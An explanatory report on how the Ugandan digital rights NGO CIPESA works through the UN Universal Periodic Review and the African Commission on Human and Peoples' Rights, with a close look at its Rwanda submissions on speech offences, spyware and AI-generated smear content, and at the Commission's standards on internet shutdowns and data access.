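# CIPESA's work with the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the UN Universal Periodic Review

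## What is CIPESA, and how do the UN review and the African Commission work?

The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA) is a non-governmental organisation in Kampala, Uganda. It works on digital rights, which are human rights such as free expression, privacy and access to information as exercised online. CIPESA dates its founding to 2004, when a British-funded programme to widen access to information and communication technology (ICT) in Africa established it as one of two centres. A report for the UK's aid ministry had found that a lack of easy, affordable and timely information was a key barrier to good ICT policy in Africa, and the centre was meant to help provide that information. CIPESA now works well beyond East and Southern Africa. *Turning Digital Transformation into Rights-Respecting Governance*, a profile of the organisation, lists more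 than 100 research reports since 2023, training for regulators and judges, and lawsuits, two of which helped strike down parts of Uganda's Computer Misuse Act. CIPESA also runs an annual conference, the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa, and a fund that has given USD 1.3 million to 67 smaller organisations since 2019.

Foundations, aid agencies and international bodies fund this work. CIPESA's *Annual Report 2024* gives that year's income as USD 5,937,168, and its *Annual Report 2023* thanks the Ford, Hewlett, Mott and Open Society foundations, UNESCO and the US Agency for International Development, among others. The Hewlett Foundation's *Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa* page lists a grant of $500,000 over two years from July 2024, and the Mott Foundation's *General Purposes* page lists $200,000 for 2024 and 2025. Spread evenly over their terms, these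 two grants together equal about 6% of CIPESA's 2024 income per year. CIPESA's recent reports to the UN also had support from Civil Society Alliances for Digital Empowerment (CADE), a four-year project that began in January 2024. CADE states that the European Union co-funds the project. EU member states are among the governments that question others in the UN review, but according to CADE's *CIPESA's role in advancing digital rights through the Universal Periodic Review*, CIPESA alone is responsible for the reports' content.

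### The Universal Periodic Review

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) is the UN Human Rights Council's procedure for examining the human rights record of every UN member state about once every four and a half years. The Council is a body of 47 elected states. The UPR began in 2008, and its fourth cycle runs from October 2022 to 2027. Governments examine one another in the UPR, whereas much other UN monitoring relies on independent experts who check whether a state has kept a particular treaty it ratified. Kumar (2025), in *The Universal Periodic Review process and its potential for promoting human rights*, points out that this design means a state is reviewed even if it has not joined some of the core human rights treaties.

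The reviewing governments receive three documents before the review. The first is a national report written by the state under review. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights prepares the other two. One compiles UN bodies' findings about the country, and the other summarises stakeholder submissions, which are written reports from civil society groups, national human rights institutions and regional bodies. CIPESA's evidence enters the official file through this summary, usually as part of a joint submission with other groups. Because the summary covers every submission, a long one may be reduced to a few sentences.

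That is one reason groups also go to Geneva. Some weeks before a review, civil society organisations brief diplomats at a pre-session, where they can explain in person which problems matter most and what they would like governments to recommend. For Rwanda's latest review, CIPESA filed its first joint submission in July 2025 and spoke at the pre-session on 27 November. The review followed in January 2026.

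The review is a dialogue between states. A delegation from the country under review presents its record, and other governments ask questions, raise concerns and make recommendations. Civil society groups cannot speak in the dialogue, and only states can make recommendations. An organisation that wants a recommendation on internet shutdowns, for instance, has to persuade at least one delegation to make it, and the delegation can soften the wording or drop the point. Each recommendation is attributed to the country that made it. In the current cycle, for example, Costa Rica recommended that the Republic of Korea keep AI systems built on big data, including surveillance systems, from violating human rights, and Korea supported the recommendation.

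OpenGlobalRights' *Can the Universal Periodic Review hold governments accountable on digital rights?* describes how hard it is to get delegations' attention among many equally legitimate requests. It adds that coalition-building, national consultations and travel to Geneva cost money that smaller groups often lack. This is why CADE's support matters to CIPESA.

The state under review must then respond to every recommendation. It can support a recommendation, which amounts to a public political commitment, or note it, which creates no commitment. It does not have to respond during the review itself. CIPESA reported that Rwanda's government said after its January 2026 review that it would hold national consultations before deciding its position. The Human Rights Council later adopts the outcome at a regular session. Adoption completes the review but does not determine whether the state has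 broken the law. The state then has until its next review to carry out the recommendations it supported, and no court or agency can compel it to do so.

Governments made more than 45,000 recommendations in the third UPR cycle, over twice as many as in the first. Kumar cites a count by the NGOs UPR Info and Access Now, in which only 483 of the 90,938 recommendations from the first three cycles, or about one in 190, used words such as "internet", "online" or "digital". The share of recommendations about digital rights is probably higher, since one about surveillance or disinformation, for instance, may contain none of those words.

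Kumar also finds that most recommendations on digital rights mirror what civil society groups had asked for. This is encouraging for an organisation like CIPESA, but it is not quite evidence of influence, because several groups and UN agencies often ask for the same thing and a diplomat may have had the idea already. The guide's publisher, the Association for Progressive Communications, also has a stake in this finding, since it regularly writes submissions and is a partner of CIPESA. UPR Info, which exists to support the process, concedes that it is hard to tell whether a change in a country came from the review or from something else.

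### The African Commission

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR) is the African Union body that promotes and interprets the African Charter, the continent's main human rights treaty. According to the ACHPR's *History* page, the Commission was inaugurated on 2 November 1987 and has its secretariat in Banjul, The Gambia. Governments nominate candidates, and the African Union's Assembly of heads of state elects the Commission's eleven members. Under the Charter, members serve in a personal capacity, not as their countries' delegates.

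Article 45 of the Charter sets out the Commission's functions. The Commission promotes human rights, which includes undertaking studies and drafting principles and rules on which African governments can base their laws. It also protects the rights in the Charter, interprets the Charter when a state or an African Union institution asks, and carries out other tasks that the Assembly gives it. Promotion is the most useful of these functions for CIPESA, because it includes the power to draft principles, which the Commission used to set standards on online expression, and the power to undertake studies, which it later used for its work on AI.

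The Commission does most of its public business at ordinary sessions. In 2026 it scheduled public sessions for the spring and autumn and a private one for July. At the public sessions it examines the periodic reports that states owe it under the Charter, hears statements on the human rights situation in Africa, and receives reports from its own members on their work since the last session. Each member follows several countries, and many also hold a thematic post. The thematic post that matters most for CIPESA is the Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information. In *Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa* (Topsy-Sonoo, 2026), the present holder reported to the spring session on both country and thematic work, and on the drafting of new guidelines on access to data.

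A special rapporteur can write to a government about an urgent case, and the Commission as a whole can adopt resolutions that condemn abuses, set out what the Charter requires or order a piece of work. The Commission also decides complaints, called communications, but complainants must normally have tried the national courts first. NGOs can bring communications on behalf of individuals, as the Universal Rights Group notes, and can submit "shadow reports" that challenge a state's account of itself.

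An organisation can take part in the African Commission's work with or without formal observer status. *Note on the Observer Status for CSOs*, a guide from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), lists the benefits of the status: the right to make an oral statement at public sessions, access to non-confidential documents, possible invitations to closed sessions, and the right to propose agenda items. Applicants must work on human rights in Africa, be registered in a state that is party to the Charter, and declare their finances. The Commission's eleven members decide on applications. In a paper for its May 2025 session, the ACHPR (2025) counted 579 NGOs with observer status. Each should report on its activities every two years, but 159 had never done so.

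These statements can prompt governments to respond. At one session, forty NGOs with observer status spoke about the situation in Africa, and Angola, Zimbabwe, Cameroon, Uganda, Tanzania and Eritrea used their right of reply, according to the ACHPR's *Final Communiqué*. Groups without observer status may attend these debates but not speak in them, according to the IDC, an NGO that obtained the status.

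Other channels are less formal. Before a session, NGOs meet at their own forum, where they agree on joint recommendations for the Commission. CIPESA took part in the October 2022 forum, and its *Digital Rights Prioritised at The 73rd Session of The ACHPR* reproduces the requests the digital rights group drew up there. Organisations also hold side events, which are meetings on the margins of a session, and send written comments when the Commission or one of its rapporteurs circulates a draft. CIPESA has done both. Sessions are also a good time to talk to the Commission's members directly, and CIVICUS, a global civil society alliance, advises groups to ask members to raise particular issues with state representatives.

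It is not clear whether CIPESA has observer status with the African Commission. Its profile mentions neither that nor consultative status, the UN equivalent, which allows an NGO to speak when the Human Rights Council adopts a UPR outcome. Its activities do not settle the question, because groups can file UPR submissions without consultative status, and CIPESA planned its October 2024 side event on shutdowns and elections with two partners, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Kenya Human Rights Commission (CIPESA, 2024). If CIPESA lacks observer status, it needs an organisation that has it, or a joint NGO statement, to contribute to the Commission's public debates.

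### Soft law and the three-part test

Most of what the Commission writes on digital rights is soft law, meaning resolutions, declarations and guidelines that interpret legal duties but do not themselves bind states as a treaty does. The African Charter binds the states that ratified it, and its Article 9 protects the right to receive information and to express opinions. In a resolution on internet shutdowns, the Commission explains to those states how it interprets Article 9. Lawyers can cite that interpretation, judges may find it persuasive, and the Commission can question a government about it when the government submits its next periodic report, but none of this forces the government to comply. In March 2024 the Commission adopted Resolution 580, urging states to refrain from shutdowns, especially around elections. Two years later, CADE's *Paradigm Initiative raises concerns over internet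 shutdowns at African human rights session* reported that Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, had found shutdowns in 15 African countries during 2025.

Free expression is not absolute, so much of the argument concerns when a government may limit it. Article 9 protects the expression of opinions "within the law", and on a literal reading a government could restrict whatever it liked by passing a statute. International human rights law closes that gap with a three-part test. A limit on expression must:

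1. be set out in law, clearly enough for people to know what it forbids;
2. serve a legitimate aim, such as national security or the rights of others;
3. be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, so that a milder measure would not have done the job.

A restriction has to pass all three parts. For example, the shutdown of internet and phone services in Ethiopia's Tigray region had lasted two years when the NGOs met in October 2022. Even if the government could point to a law that allowed the shutdown and a real wartime security aim, it would still have to show why it had to cut off a whole population for years, when the effects reached far beyond any fighters. At the forum, Thobekile Matimbe of Paradigm Initiative stressed the harm that shutdowns do to education, health and other social rights. A measure that broad and long seems unlikely to pass the third part.

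The NGOs applied the same test in their own recommendations. They asked states to stop "unnecessarily" imposing shutdowns, and said any unavoidable disruption should be narrow, lawful, necessary and proportionate. They did not ask for a complete ban, so a government could try to use this wording to defend a shutdown.

### How the two routes differ

In the UPR, governments make recommendations to one country. These can be very specific, and the country has to answer each one on the record, so campaigners at home can quote its answers back to it. But the recommendations depend on what other governments are willing to say, and diplomats consider trade and alliances as well as human rights. A single recommendation also sets no standard for other countries, although Kumar cites research suggesting that a pattern of them may indicate an emerging consensus among states.

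The African Commission, by contrast, can write a standard for every state that is party to the Charter, and its members are independent experts whom an NGO can try to persuade with legal arguments. Their independence has limits. ISHR reports that the African Union's Executive Council, a body of government ministers, directly instructed the Commission not to grant observer status to the Coalition of African Lesbians. States also don't have to reply to a new Commission resolution, whereas the UPR requires a government to say whether it supports a recommendation.

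## What has CIPESA reported to the Universal Periodic Review, and how did states respond?

CIPESA has worked on the UPR since 2018, when it joined the digital rights foundation Small Media and several regional partners in a project to get more African groups using the review. By 2022, according to CIPESA's *Advancing Internet Freedom in Africa Through the Universal Periodic Review*, they had made submissions on digital rights in 16 countries, including Rwanda, Liberia, Tanzania and Uganda. CIPESA has since filed again on at least Rwanda, Liberia and Tanzania.

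Between July 2019 and December 2021, the partners also surveyed 134 people from the same 16 countries to find out who was already taking part in the UPR. Respondents included activists, academics, lawyers, journalists, diplomats, government officials and staff of civil society organisations. About 27% had joined a national consultation on the UPR, and one in four had helped with a stakeholder submission. Only a third had received training on the process. Organisations based outside Africa had often led the submissions that respondents worked on.

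These figures do not describe African civil society as a whole. The respondents came only from countries where the project worked, averaged about eight per country, and included officials and diplomats as well as activists. People who agree to answer questions about the UPR have probably heard of it, so the share of African NGOs that have ever worked on a submission may well be lower than a quarter.

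CIPESA and Small Media used the survey results to plan their training. In March 2022 they brought groups from the 16 countries to Kampala for three days of training on legal standards, research, campaigning and coalition-building. In September they ran a workshop in Lusaka for 32 people, who practised lobbying by presenting their countries' problems and proposed reforms to a UN delegate. Participants also discussed how the pandemic had moved much of the UPR online, which saved the fare to Geneva but excluded people without a reliable internet connection. The survey ended before either workshop, so its results don't measure whether the training worked.

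### Three submissions on Rwanda

Rwanda's fourth review, in January 2026, offers the best view of what becomes of CIPESA's requests. CIPESA co-wrote three of the 32 submissions that the UN human rights office (OHCHR) condensed into OHCHR's *Summary of stakeholders' submissions on Rwanda* (2025). The office gives each joint submission a number:

- JS13, with the Pan African Lawyers Union (PALU), covers free expression, censorship, digital inclusion and data protection.
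- JS12, with Small Media, the University of Birmingham and the free expression organisation ARTICLE 19, checks Rwanda's progress against its own plan for carrying out the recommendations of its 2021 review.
- JS2, with the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), covers online expression, surveillance, unequal access to the internet and online violence against women.

OHCHR included CIPESA's evidence in its summary, citing at least one of the three submissions in 15 of the 80 paragraphs, on subjects from the price of internet access to the blocking of the publishing platform Medium.

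CIPESA and its partners credited Rwanda for its 2021 data protection law and its online platform for public services, among other things. Their main complaint was that the government had expanded digital services while continuing to punish people for what they said online.

### The request to repeal five speech offences

The most specific demand appears in APC and CIPESA's *Joint stakeholder report*. The two organisations asked Rwanda to repeal five articles of its 2018 Penal Code, which they describe as follows:

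| Article | Conduct it covers | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | Spreading edited words or images without indicating the changes | 1 year |
| 164 | Using speech, writing or other acts to stir up division or unrest on the basis of discrimination | 7 years |
| 194 | Spreading false information or harmful propaganda to cause hostile opinion abroad or disaffection at home | 10 years |
| 233 | Humiliating national authorities or public servants, including in cartoons | 2 years, doubled for top officials or during a parliamentary session |
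| 253 | Refusing to answer intelligence or security officers' questions, or answering falsely | 6 months |

APC and CIPESA argued that the authorities use such laws against journalists and human rights defenders. They cited, for example, Yvonne Idamange, a YouTuber critical of the government, whom a court convicted under article 194 in September 2021 and sentenced to 15 years. The article's maximum is ten years, so the sentence presumably covered other offences too. They also argued that article 253 in effect forces journalists to reveal their sources.

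The case for repealing article 194 is stronger than the case for repealing article 164. Article 194 makes hostile foreign opinion of the government an element of a crime, which is hard to reconcile with any right to criticise the government. Article 164 concerns incitement to discrimination, which international law allows states to prohibit, and Rwanda's government ties its speech laws to the 1994 genocide. A government could reasonably reply that article 164 needs a narrower definition, not repeal. APC and CIPESA took that approach to Rwanda's 2018 Cybercrime Law. They said its vague restrictions on disinformation failed the three-part test, and asked the government to amend it. Rwanda's Supreme Court had rejected a free speech challenge to the law in June 2025.

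Article 233 may already have lost some of its force. UPROAR's *Rwanda*, a page from a project that supports digital rights advocacy at the UPR, states that the Supreme Court decriminalised the humiliation of public figures in 2019. APC and CIPESA do not mention this ruling. If it covers everything in article 233, repeal would remove the article from the statute book but would not end any prosecutions.

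OHCHR's summary left out most of the detail in the request. It reported APC and CIPESA's view that Rwandan law still contained provisions that unduly restricted speech and were used to target journalists and human rights defenders. It omitted the article numbers and the word "repeal", so a diplomat who read only the summary would not have known which laws to name. A footnote gives the page on which the two organisations made their recommendations.

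APC and CIPESA cited 17 recommendations from 2021 as contrary to Rwanda's current law, but Rwanda had supported only five of them. OHCHR's summary mentioned only those five, which makes this part of the argument stronger because it holds the government to promises it made.

CIPESA again cited the articles by number at the pre-session in Geneva on 27 November 2025. In CIPESA and APC's *Statement on the UPR Pre-session 51 on the Republic of Rwanda* (2025), CIPESA's Patricia Ainembabazi asked for the repeal of all five articles and the withdrawal of cases against people prosecuted for legitimate online expression. ARTICLE 19 drew on its joint submission with CIPESA at the same pre-session, and its *UPR Pre-session on Rwanda* (2025) called on Rwanda to decriminalise defamation and to repeal or amend vague speech offences. Ainembabazi wrote in *Addressing Online Harms Ahead of Rwanda's 2026 UPR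 Review* that several missions had said they were eager to make strong recommendations.

A hundred states took the floor at the review on 21 January 2026. Three of them published recommendations that show how the subject of free expression could survive while the specific request disappeared:

- Australia, in DFAT's *51st session universal periodic review* (2026), a collection of statements from its foreign ministry, recommended that Rwanda uphold freedom of expression and association, "including by protecting journalists".
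- Norway, in the Government of Norway's *Recommendations to Rwanda* (2026), recommended that Rwanda ensure freedom of expression and let journalists work freely, independently and safely.
- The United Kingdom, in the UK Government's *UPR51* (2026), recommended that Rwanda's review of media policy enable all journalists, including citizen journalists and online commentators, to work safely and freely.

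None of the three named an article of the Penal Code. Australia was much more specific five years earlier. In DFAT's *Universal Periodic Review of Rwanda* (2021), it recommended repealing the offence of insulting or defaming the President and the false-information offence, which is now one of CIPESA's five targets.

The British recommendation comes closest to something CIPESA had asked for. All three of CIPESA's partners in the JS12 submission, and APC in JS2, wanted the legal definition of a journalist to cover bloggers and citizen journalists. But Canada had recommended the same change in 2021, so the UK could have taken the idea from several sources.

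Rwanda formally answered on 30 June 2026, announcing that it had supported 249 of 286 recommendations and noted 37 (Government of Rwanda, *Rwanda's Statements during the Adoption of its Fourth-Cycle UPR Outcome*, 2026). It did not list the recommendations in its speech or mention any of the five articles, so it is unclear whether any state recommended repealing them in 2026 or, if one did, how Rwanda answered.

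### The AI points

CIPESA raised two problems with AI in Rwanda, one of which was the use of AI-generated content against government critics. CIPESA and PALU's *Joint Stakeholder Submission to the Fourth Cycle of the Universal Periodic Review* (2025) describes a January 2024 campaign of pro-government trolling and AI-generated content against two opposition politicians, Diane Rwigara and Victoire Ingabire Umuhoza. Some of the AI-generated material falsely linked Ingabire to rebel groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The submission relies on a report by Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political freedom, and does not claim that the government ordered the campaign.

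OHCHR included this point in its summary, without the two women's names. But CIPESA and PALU's recommendations do not specifically address AI-generated content. The closest ones concern online harassment and gender-based violence. A delegation that wanted to act on the evidence would have had to decide for itself what to ask of Rwanda.

APC and CIPESA's other concern was surveillance. They asked that, until adequate safeguards are in place, Rwanda not use or transfer new technologies, including AI applications and spyware, that cannot be operated in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to rights. They cited a 2025 Human Rights Council resolution on human rights defenders and new technologies alongside this request. This would still allow Rwanda to use AI that meets the standard. In her speech, Ainembabazi shortened the request to ending the use of AI systems and spyware that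 cannot comply with human rights standards, while CIPESA and APC's slides kept the fuller version.

The evidence behind this request concerns spyware more than AI. APC and CIPESA gave no example of the Rwandan state using an AI system for surveillance. They wrote that Rwandan authorities had "potentially targeted" over 3,500 people with Pegasus, a program that NSO Group sells for breaking into phones. The Geneva statement dropped "potentially", but selecting someone as a possible target does not prove that their phone was attacked.

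OHCHR's summary covers the spyware allegations but not the call to stop using such systems. Australia, Norway and the UK did not address AI or spyware in their published recommendations.

### Does more support mean more reform?

Rwanda supported 56% of the recommendations it received in 2021 and 87% in 2026. Its explanation of how it chose gives some reason for caution about this increase. The government said it had supported recommendations "consistent with our laws, policies and capacities". It noted, rather than supported, those that needed more domestic consideration or did not fully reflect the national context. Its examples were recommendations based on distinct ethnic categories, which it said conflicted with a constitution that promotes national unity, and recommendations on matters for which it said Rwandan institutions already offered effective remedies.

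If Rwanda applied the first criterion literally, requests to repeal existing laws would be among the hardest for it to support. It could much more easily support a general request to protect free expression, which its constitution already guarantees.

The 2021 results fit this pattern, with some exceptions. At the Human Rights Council that year, ARTICLE 19 counted 35 recommendations on expression, access to information and media freedom. Rwanda supported 14 of them, or 40%, a lower share than for all the recommendations it received. ARTICLE 19 and Access Now, a digital rights group, list the text of each one. Rwanda supported Lithuania's recommendation to eliminate all provisions that undermine freedom of expression, but noted Australia's recommendation to repeal two particular offences. Taken literally, Lithuania's recommendation would seem to require the repeal that Australia recommended.

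Rwanda did not always support vaguely worded recommendations either. Spain's recommendation to remove "any provision that violates the right to freedom of expression" was almost the same as Lithuania's, and Rwanda noted it. ARTICLE 19 called the government's approach to the safety of journalists "ambiguous" because Rwanda supported some recommendations on the subject and noted others.

Rwanda at first deferred 49 recommendations in 2021, five of which were on the ARTICLE 19 and Access Now list. It explained its final position in an addendum to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2021). It declined four of the five, which concerned attacks against journalists and critics, saying they included "inaccurate assumptions or assertions". In the fifth, Slovenia asked Rwanda to bring the offence of inciting genocide into line with free speech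 standards. Rwanda replied that the law already met those standards.

So the support rate depends partly on what other governments recommend. If more of them did what Australia did, and replaced a call to repeal a specific law with a general appeal, Rwanda could support a larger share of recommendations without changing its position on any law. Finding out whether that explains much of the rise from 56% to 87% would require comparing all 570 recommendations.

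A state's support for a recommendation does not guarantee that it will implement it, and Rwanda and its critics disagree about how much it implemented after 2021. Rwanda's Ministry of Justice's *Rwanda Validates Its 4th UPR Report* (2025) states that the country had implemented all 160 recommendations it had supported. Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the Universal Periodic Review of Rwanda* (2025) found "little to no progress" in areas including freedom of speech and association.

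The disagreement is partly about what counts as implementation. When Justice Minister Emmanuel Ugirashebuja presented Rwanda's record in January 2026, he cited 992 journalists trained and 39 public campaigns on media freedom (Government of Rwanda, 2026). The campaigns are a fair way to carry out the Maldives' 2021 recommendation that Rwanda raise public awareness of its media laws, but they do not carry out Lithuania's recommendation, which requires changes to the law.

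Ugirashebuja did report one such change. In December 2023 Rwanda repealed provisions that made it a crime to humiliate or insult foreign officials. Article 233, by contrast, protects Rwanda's own authorities. He added that Rwanda was revising its media law in consultation with journalists' associations and civil society. In June 2026 the government also cited a new law that it said made the national human rights commission more independent.

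ARTICLE 19 had found in November 2025 that false-information offences and criminal defamation were still in force and that the Media Law still did not recognise bloggers. In 2021 Rwanda had also supported a British recommendation to make state authorities comply with the Access to Information Law. ARTICLE 19 reported that many institutions still denied or delayed requests, and that no independent body had monitored compliance since the Ombudsman lost that role. Rwanda's support for the recommendation did not ensure compliance, but the recommendation's specificity made the failure easier to see.

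Arrests also continued. According to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights*, investigators arrested Ingabire at her home on 19 June 2025 in connection with a case against nine people, most of them members of her unregistered party.

Organisations differ on how many recommendations Rwanda received on free expression in 2021, so anyone tracking its promises has to choose a count. ARTICLE 19 found 35 on expression and related rights, while CIPESA and APC found 32 on free speech and the press. CIVICUS and the Kenyan minority rights organisation CEMIRIDE counted 24 on expression and opinion, of which Rwanda supported 11. The counts differ mainly because one recommendation often covers several rights. Sweden's, for example, covered assembly, association and expression, and each organisation had to decide how to classify it. CIPESA and APC's own categories overlap, since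 they list 24 recommendations on free speech and 17 on protecting journalists and human rights defenders, which adds up to 41, not 32. There are also simple errors, such as OHCHR reporting that Human Rights Watch counted 13 supported recommendations on expression and information when the footnote lists 14.

These differences are mostly harmless unless someone compares one organisation's figure for 2021 with another's for 2026. A more serious problem is that CIPESA and APC write in their Geneva slides that Rwanda "supported most recommendations", directly after giving the figure of 32 on free expression. Rwanda did support most of the 284 recommendations overall, but by ARTICLE 19's count it only noted most of those on expression.

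### Liberia, Tanzania and Uganda

When CIPESA and the West Africa ICT Action Network wrote their 2025 submission on Liberia, they had few earlier promises on digital rights to hold the government to. Governments had made 218 recommendations to Liberia in 2020, and CADE reports that only two addressed digital rights. The two organizations therefore first had to get delegations interested in the subject.

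CIPESA and its partner again named particular offences in their submission on Liberia. Wanyama's *CIPESA Submits Report on the State of Digital Rights in Liberia* lists three sections of the Penal Law that they wanted Liberia to repeal. Section 11.11 penalises publicly accusing the President of misconduct, even if the accusation is true. The other two cover sedition and statements that could harm public officials' reputations. CIPESA and its partner also asked for a data protection law, penalties for officials who unjustifiably withhold public information, and investigations into the killing of journalists. They credited Liberia with a press freedom act that decriminalised defamation. CADE describes the submission but doesn't report Liberia's answer, so the submission's effect is unclear.

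CIPESA, PALU and the Tanzanian organisation JamiiAfrica filed a joint submission on Tanzania on 10 April 2026. They recognised that the country had adopted a data protection law, changed its media regulation and widened internet access, but argued that restrictive content rules, surveillance, blocked platforms and action against online critics had undermined these gains. They asked Tanzania to remove criminal penalties for online speech, end arbitrary shutdowns and platform suspensions, and put surveillance under judicial oversight.

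Tanzania's review took place on 5 November 2026. Rwanda took about five months to give its final answer, and on a similar timetable Tanzania's would come in spring 2027. Work inside the country may affect that answer. According to a participant's account of the Lusaka workshop, Tanzania supported significantly more recommendations after civil society groups began working with members of parliament. The account gives no figures, and other governments may simply have made easier recommendations.

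According to the same account, Uganda, CIPESA's home country, rejected (in UPR terms, "noted") every recommendation it received on digital rights. The account does not identify the review or list the recommendations, so the claim needs checking against the UN record. If it is correct, the review gave campaigners no digital rights commitments to cite when pressing the government.

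## How does the African Commission protect expression and information online, and what part does CIPESA play?

The African Commission wants every party to the African Charter to repeal several of the offences that CIPESA wants Rwanda and Liberia to repeal. Principle 22 of the Commission's *Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (2019) requires states to repeal laws against sedition, insult and false news. That covers much of articles 194 and 233 of Rwanda's Penal Code, as well as Liberia's sedition offence. Rwanda's article 164 is a harder case, because Principle 23 requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence and allows criminal penalties for the most severe cases.

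The Declaration is the most detailed of the standards that the Commission has built on Article 9 of the Charter.

### From Article 9 to the 2019 Declaration

Article 9 does not mention the internet, but the Commission applied it to the internet in Resolution 362, adopted in Banjul on 4 November 2016. APC reported that the Commission was responding to an "emerging practice" of governments cutting off the internet, social media and messaging services, increasingly during elections. The Commission called on states to pass laws and take other measures to guarantee people's right to information and expression through internet access. It also asked the Special Rapporteur to take account of the internet when revising its 2002 declaration on free expression.

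In Resolution 362, the Commission also recognised the value of the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms, which African media groups, human rights defenders and internet organisations had developed over two years. Its mention of the declaration by name is unusually clear evidence of civil society influence.

Ilori (2024), in *Protecting digital rights through soft law*, traces how the Commission then revised the 2002 declaration. Fifteen experts drafted the new text, and in 2019 the Commission sent it to every state party and invited public comments. It adopted the result that November. These are the main provisions on the internet:

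| Principle | Subject | What states must do |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Internet access | Work towards universal, affordable and meaningful access, including through community networks and digital literacy |
| 38 | Blocking and shutdowns | Not block or filter content unless human rights law permits it; not disrupt internet access for all or part of the population; not impose taxes that undermine affordable access |
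| 39 | Platforms and internet providers | Not require companies to monitor users' content proactively; normally leave removal orders to independent courts; ensure that companies' AI and algorithms respect human rights |
| 40 | Privacy and encryption | Respect anonymous and confidential communication; not weaken encryption unless human rights law permits it |
| 41 | Surveillance | Not carry out mass surveillance; allow targeted surveillance only with a judge's prior approval, limits on its scope, later notification and independent review |

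Principle 38(2), on shutdowns, contains no exception. This is stricter than what the NGOs asked for at their October 2022 forum, where they accepted that some narrow disruptions might be unavoidable. A government could still argue that the three-part test in Principle 9, which covers limits on expression generally, allows a shutdown in an extreme case.

Other provisions leave states more discretion. Principle 41 permits targeted surveillance on specific and reasonable suspicion of a serious crime "or for any other legitimate aim", a phrase that could cover a great deal. Principle 39(6), on algorithms, applies to AI that internet intermediaries develop or use, so it would not cover a police force's own facial recognition system, although the rules on privacy and surveillance might still apply.

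Ilori points out that the African Charter has no article on privacy, so Principles 40 and 41 fill a gap. This makes them useful but also easier to resist, since a government can argue that it didn't accept a duty to protect privacy when it ratified the Charter. That argument would be harder to make about shutdowns, which directly affect the rights in Article 9.

### Shutdowns, data and information integrity

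Resolution 580, of March 2024, applies the rule on shutdowns to elections. In it, the Commission called on states not to order the interruption of telecommunications, the internet or other digital platforms before, during or after a vote, according to Media Rights Agenda's *ACHPR Calls on African States to Refrain from Shutting Down the Internet*. The Commission also said that internet and telecommunications providers should warn users of possible disruptions and work to end them quickly, according to Wanyama (2024) in *Resolution on Internet Shutdowns and Elections in Africa*. The demand on states adds little to Principle 38, which already applies all year, but it gives campaigners a short text to show governments before polling day. The Commission built on it in 2026 with Resolution 655, a broader resolution on elections, according to the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights.

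The Commission has also been drafting guidelines on access to data, which it called for in Resolution 620 in late 2024. Topsy-Sonoo's *Intersession Report* (2026) explains that the right to information should extend to datasets and metadata as well as documents. A journalist could then ask for the figures behind a government report. Under the draft, public bodies would disclose as much data as possible, and researchers working in the public interest would have access to data held by online platforms. States would also adopt open data policies and bring the African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data protection into national law. The Commission invited comments on the draft from 15 April to 14 July 2026.

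A second set of guidelines comes from Resolution 630 of 2025. The resolution's full title, given in the Press Council of South Africa's *African Commission Resolutions on public interest content, information integrity welcomed*, refers to helping states monitor technology companies' duty "to maintain information integrity through independent fact-checking". Information integrity means, roughly, that people can find accurate and reliable information. Moxii Africa, a South African media monitoring organisation, is helping the Special Rapporteur with the text. The Commission reviewed a draft in July 2026 and set a deadline of 21 December for public comments. A companion resolution, Resolution 631, calls for guidelines on public interest content on platforms.

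These guidelines carry a risk, because governments often cite disinformation to justify restricting the internet. In February 2026 Gabon suspended access to Facebook, WhatsApp, TikTok and other services, reportedly to stop false information. If the guidelines give states a role in monitoring how companies handle falsehoods, they will also have to stop governments from using that role to silence critics. In April 2026 Topsy-Sonoo joined in commending The Gambia for opening a centre to respond to disinformation, but warned that such measures must not violate free expression.

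### CIPESA's contributions

CIPESA has claimed some credit for Resolution 580. Its programmes manager, Ashnah Kalemera, said the resolution "reflects CIPESA's and partners' consistent advocacy against network disruptions in Africa". That is plausible, but CIPESA was not the only organisation pressing for it. Orji's *Advocates Push African Nations to Protect Digital Rights* links the resolution to work by Paradigm Initiative, while the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals record high internet shutdowns in Africa* attributes it to the rise in shutdowns. All three accounts could be right, and none shows how much CIPESA contributed.

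After the resolution, CIPESA turned to getting people to use it. On 22 October 2024, during the Commission's 81st session in Banjul, it held the side event on shutdowns and elections that it had planned with two partner organisations. Ainembabazi (2024), in *ACHPR 81st Ordinary Session*, records the main proposals:

- Civil society groups should develop toolkits based on the Commission's resolutions, and take part when national election task forces ask for comments.
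- Researchers should document the social harm of shutdowns, for example to victims of violence who seek help online, so that lawyers can use the evidence in court.
- Governments should answer disinformation with targeted policies and digital literacy programmes.

The speakers also presented a new toolkit to help national human rights institutions monitor and report shutdowns. CIPESA had listed the Special Rapporteur as a speaker, subject to confirmation, but Ainembabazi's account does not mention her taking part. Most proposals were for campaigners, researchers and governments, so there was little for the Commission to adopt. Resolution 655 draws on the Commission's earlier work on shutdowns, but it would probably have done so without the event.

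CIPESA contributed to the Resolution 630 guidelines mainly by providing a venue. Participants at its 2025 Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa, in Windhoek, discussed what should inform the guidelines. In *Information Integrity as Africa Shapes Digital Platforms Governance*, Namumba reports that Moxii Africa asked them what information integrity means in countries with different languages, levels of connectivity and experiences of elections and conflict. The forum probably made it easier to reach people from many countries. But Moxii held about 30 in-person consultations across Africa, and Namumba does not attribute any part of the draft to the Windhoek discussions or to a proposal from CIPESA.

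CIPESA's position on the Commission's draft declaration on human rights defenders, which CIPESA also calls a proclamation, is much better documented. In May 2026 it commented on the draft with the Digital Rights Alliance Africa, a network that CIPESA and the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law had founded. Their main objection in CIPESA's *Submission on the Call for Input by the African Commission* (2026) was that the draft counted the state, including the police and the military, among human rights defenders. They argued that this blurs the line between people who hold rights and the authorities that must protect them. For instance, a police force accused of beating protesters might claim to be a defender.

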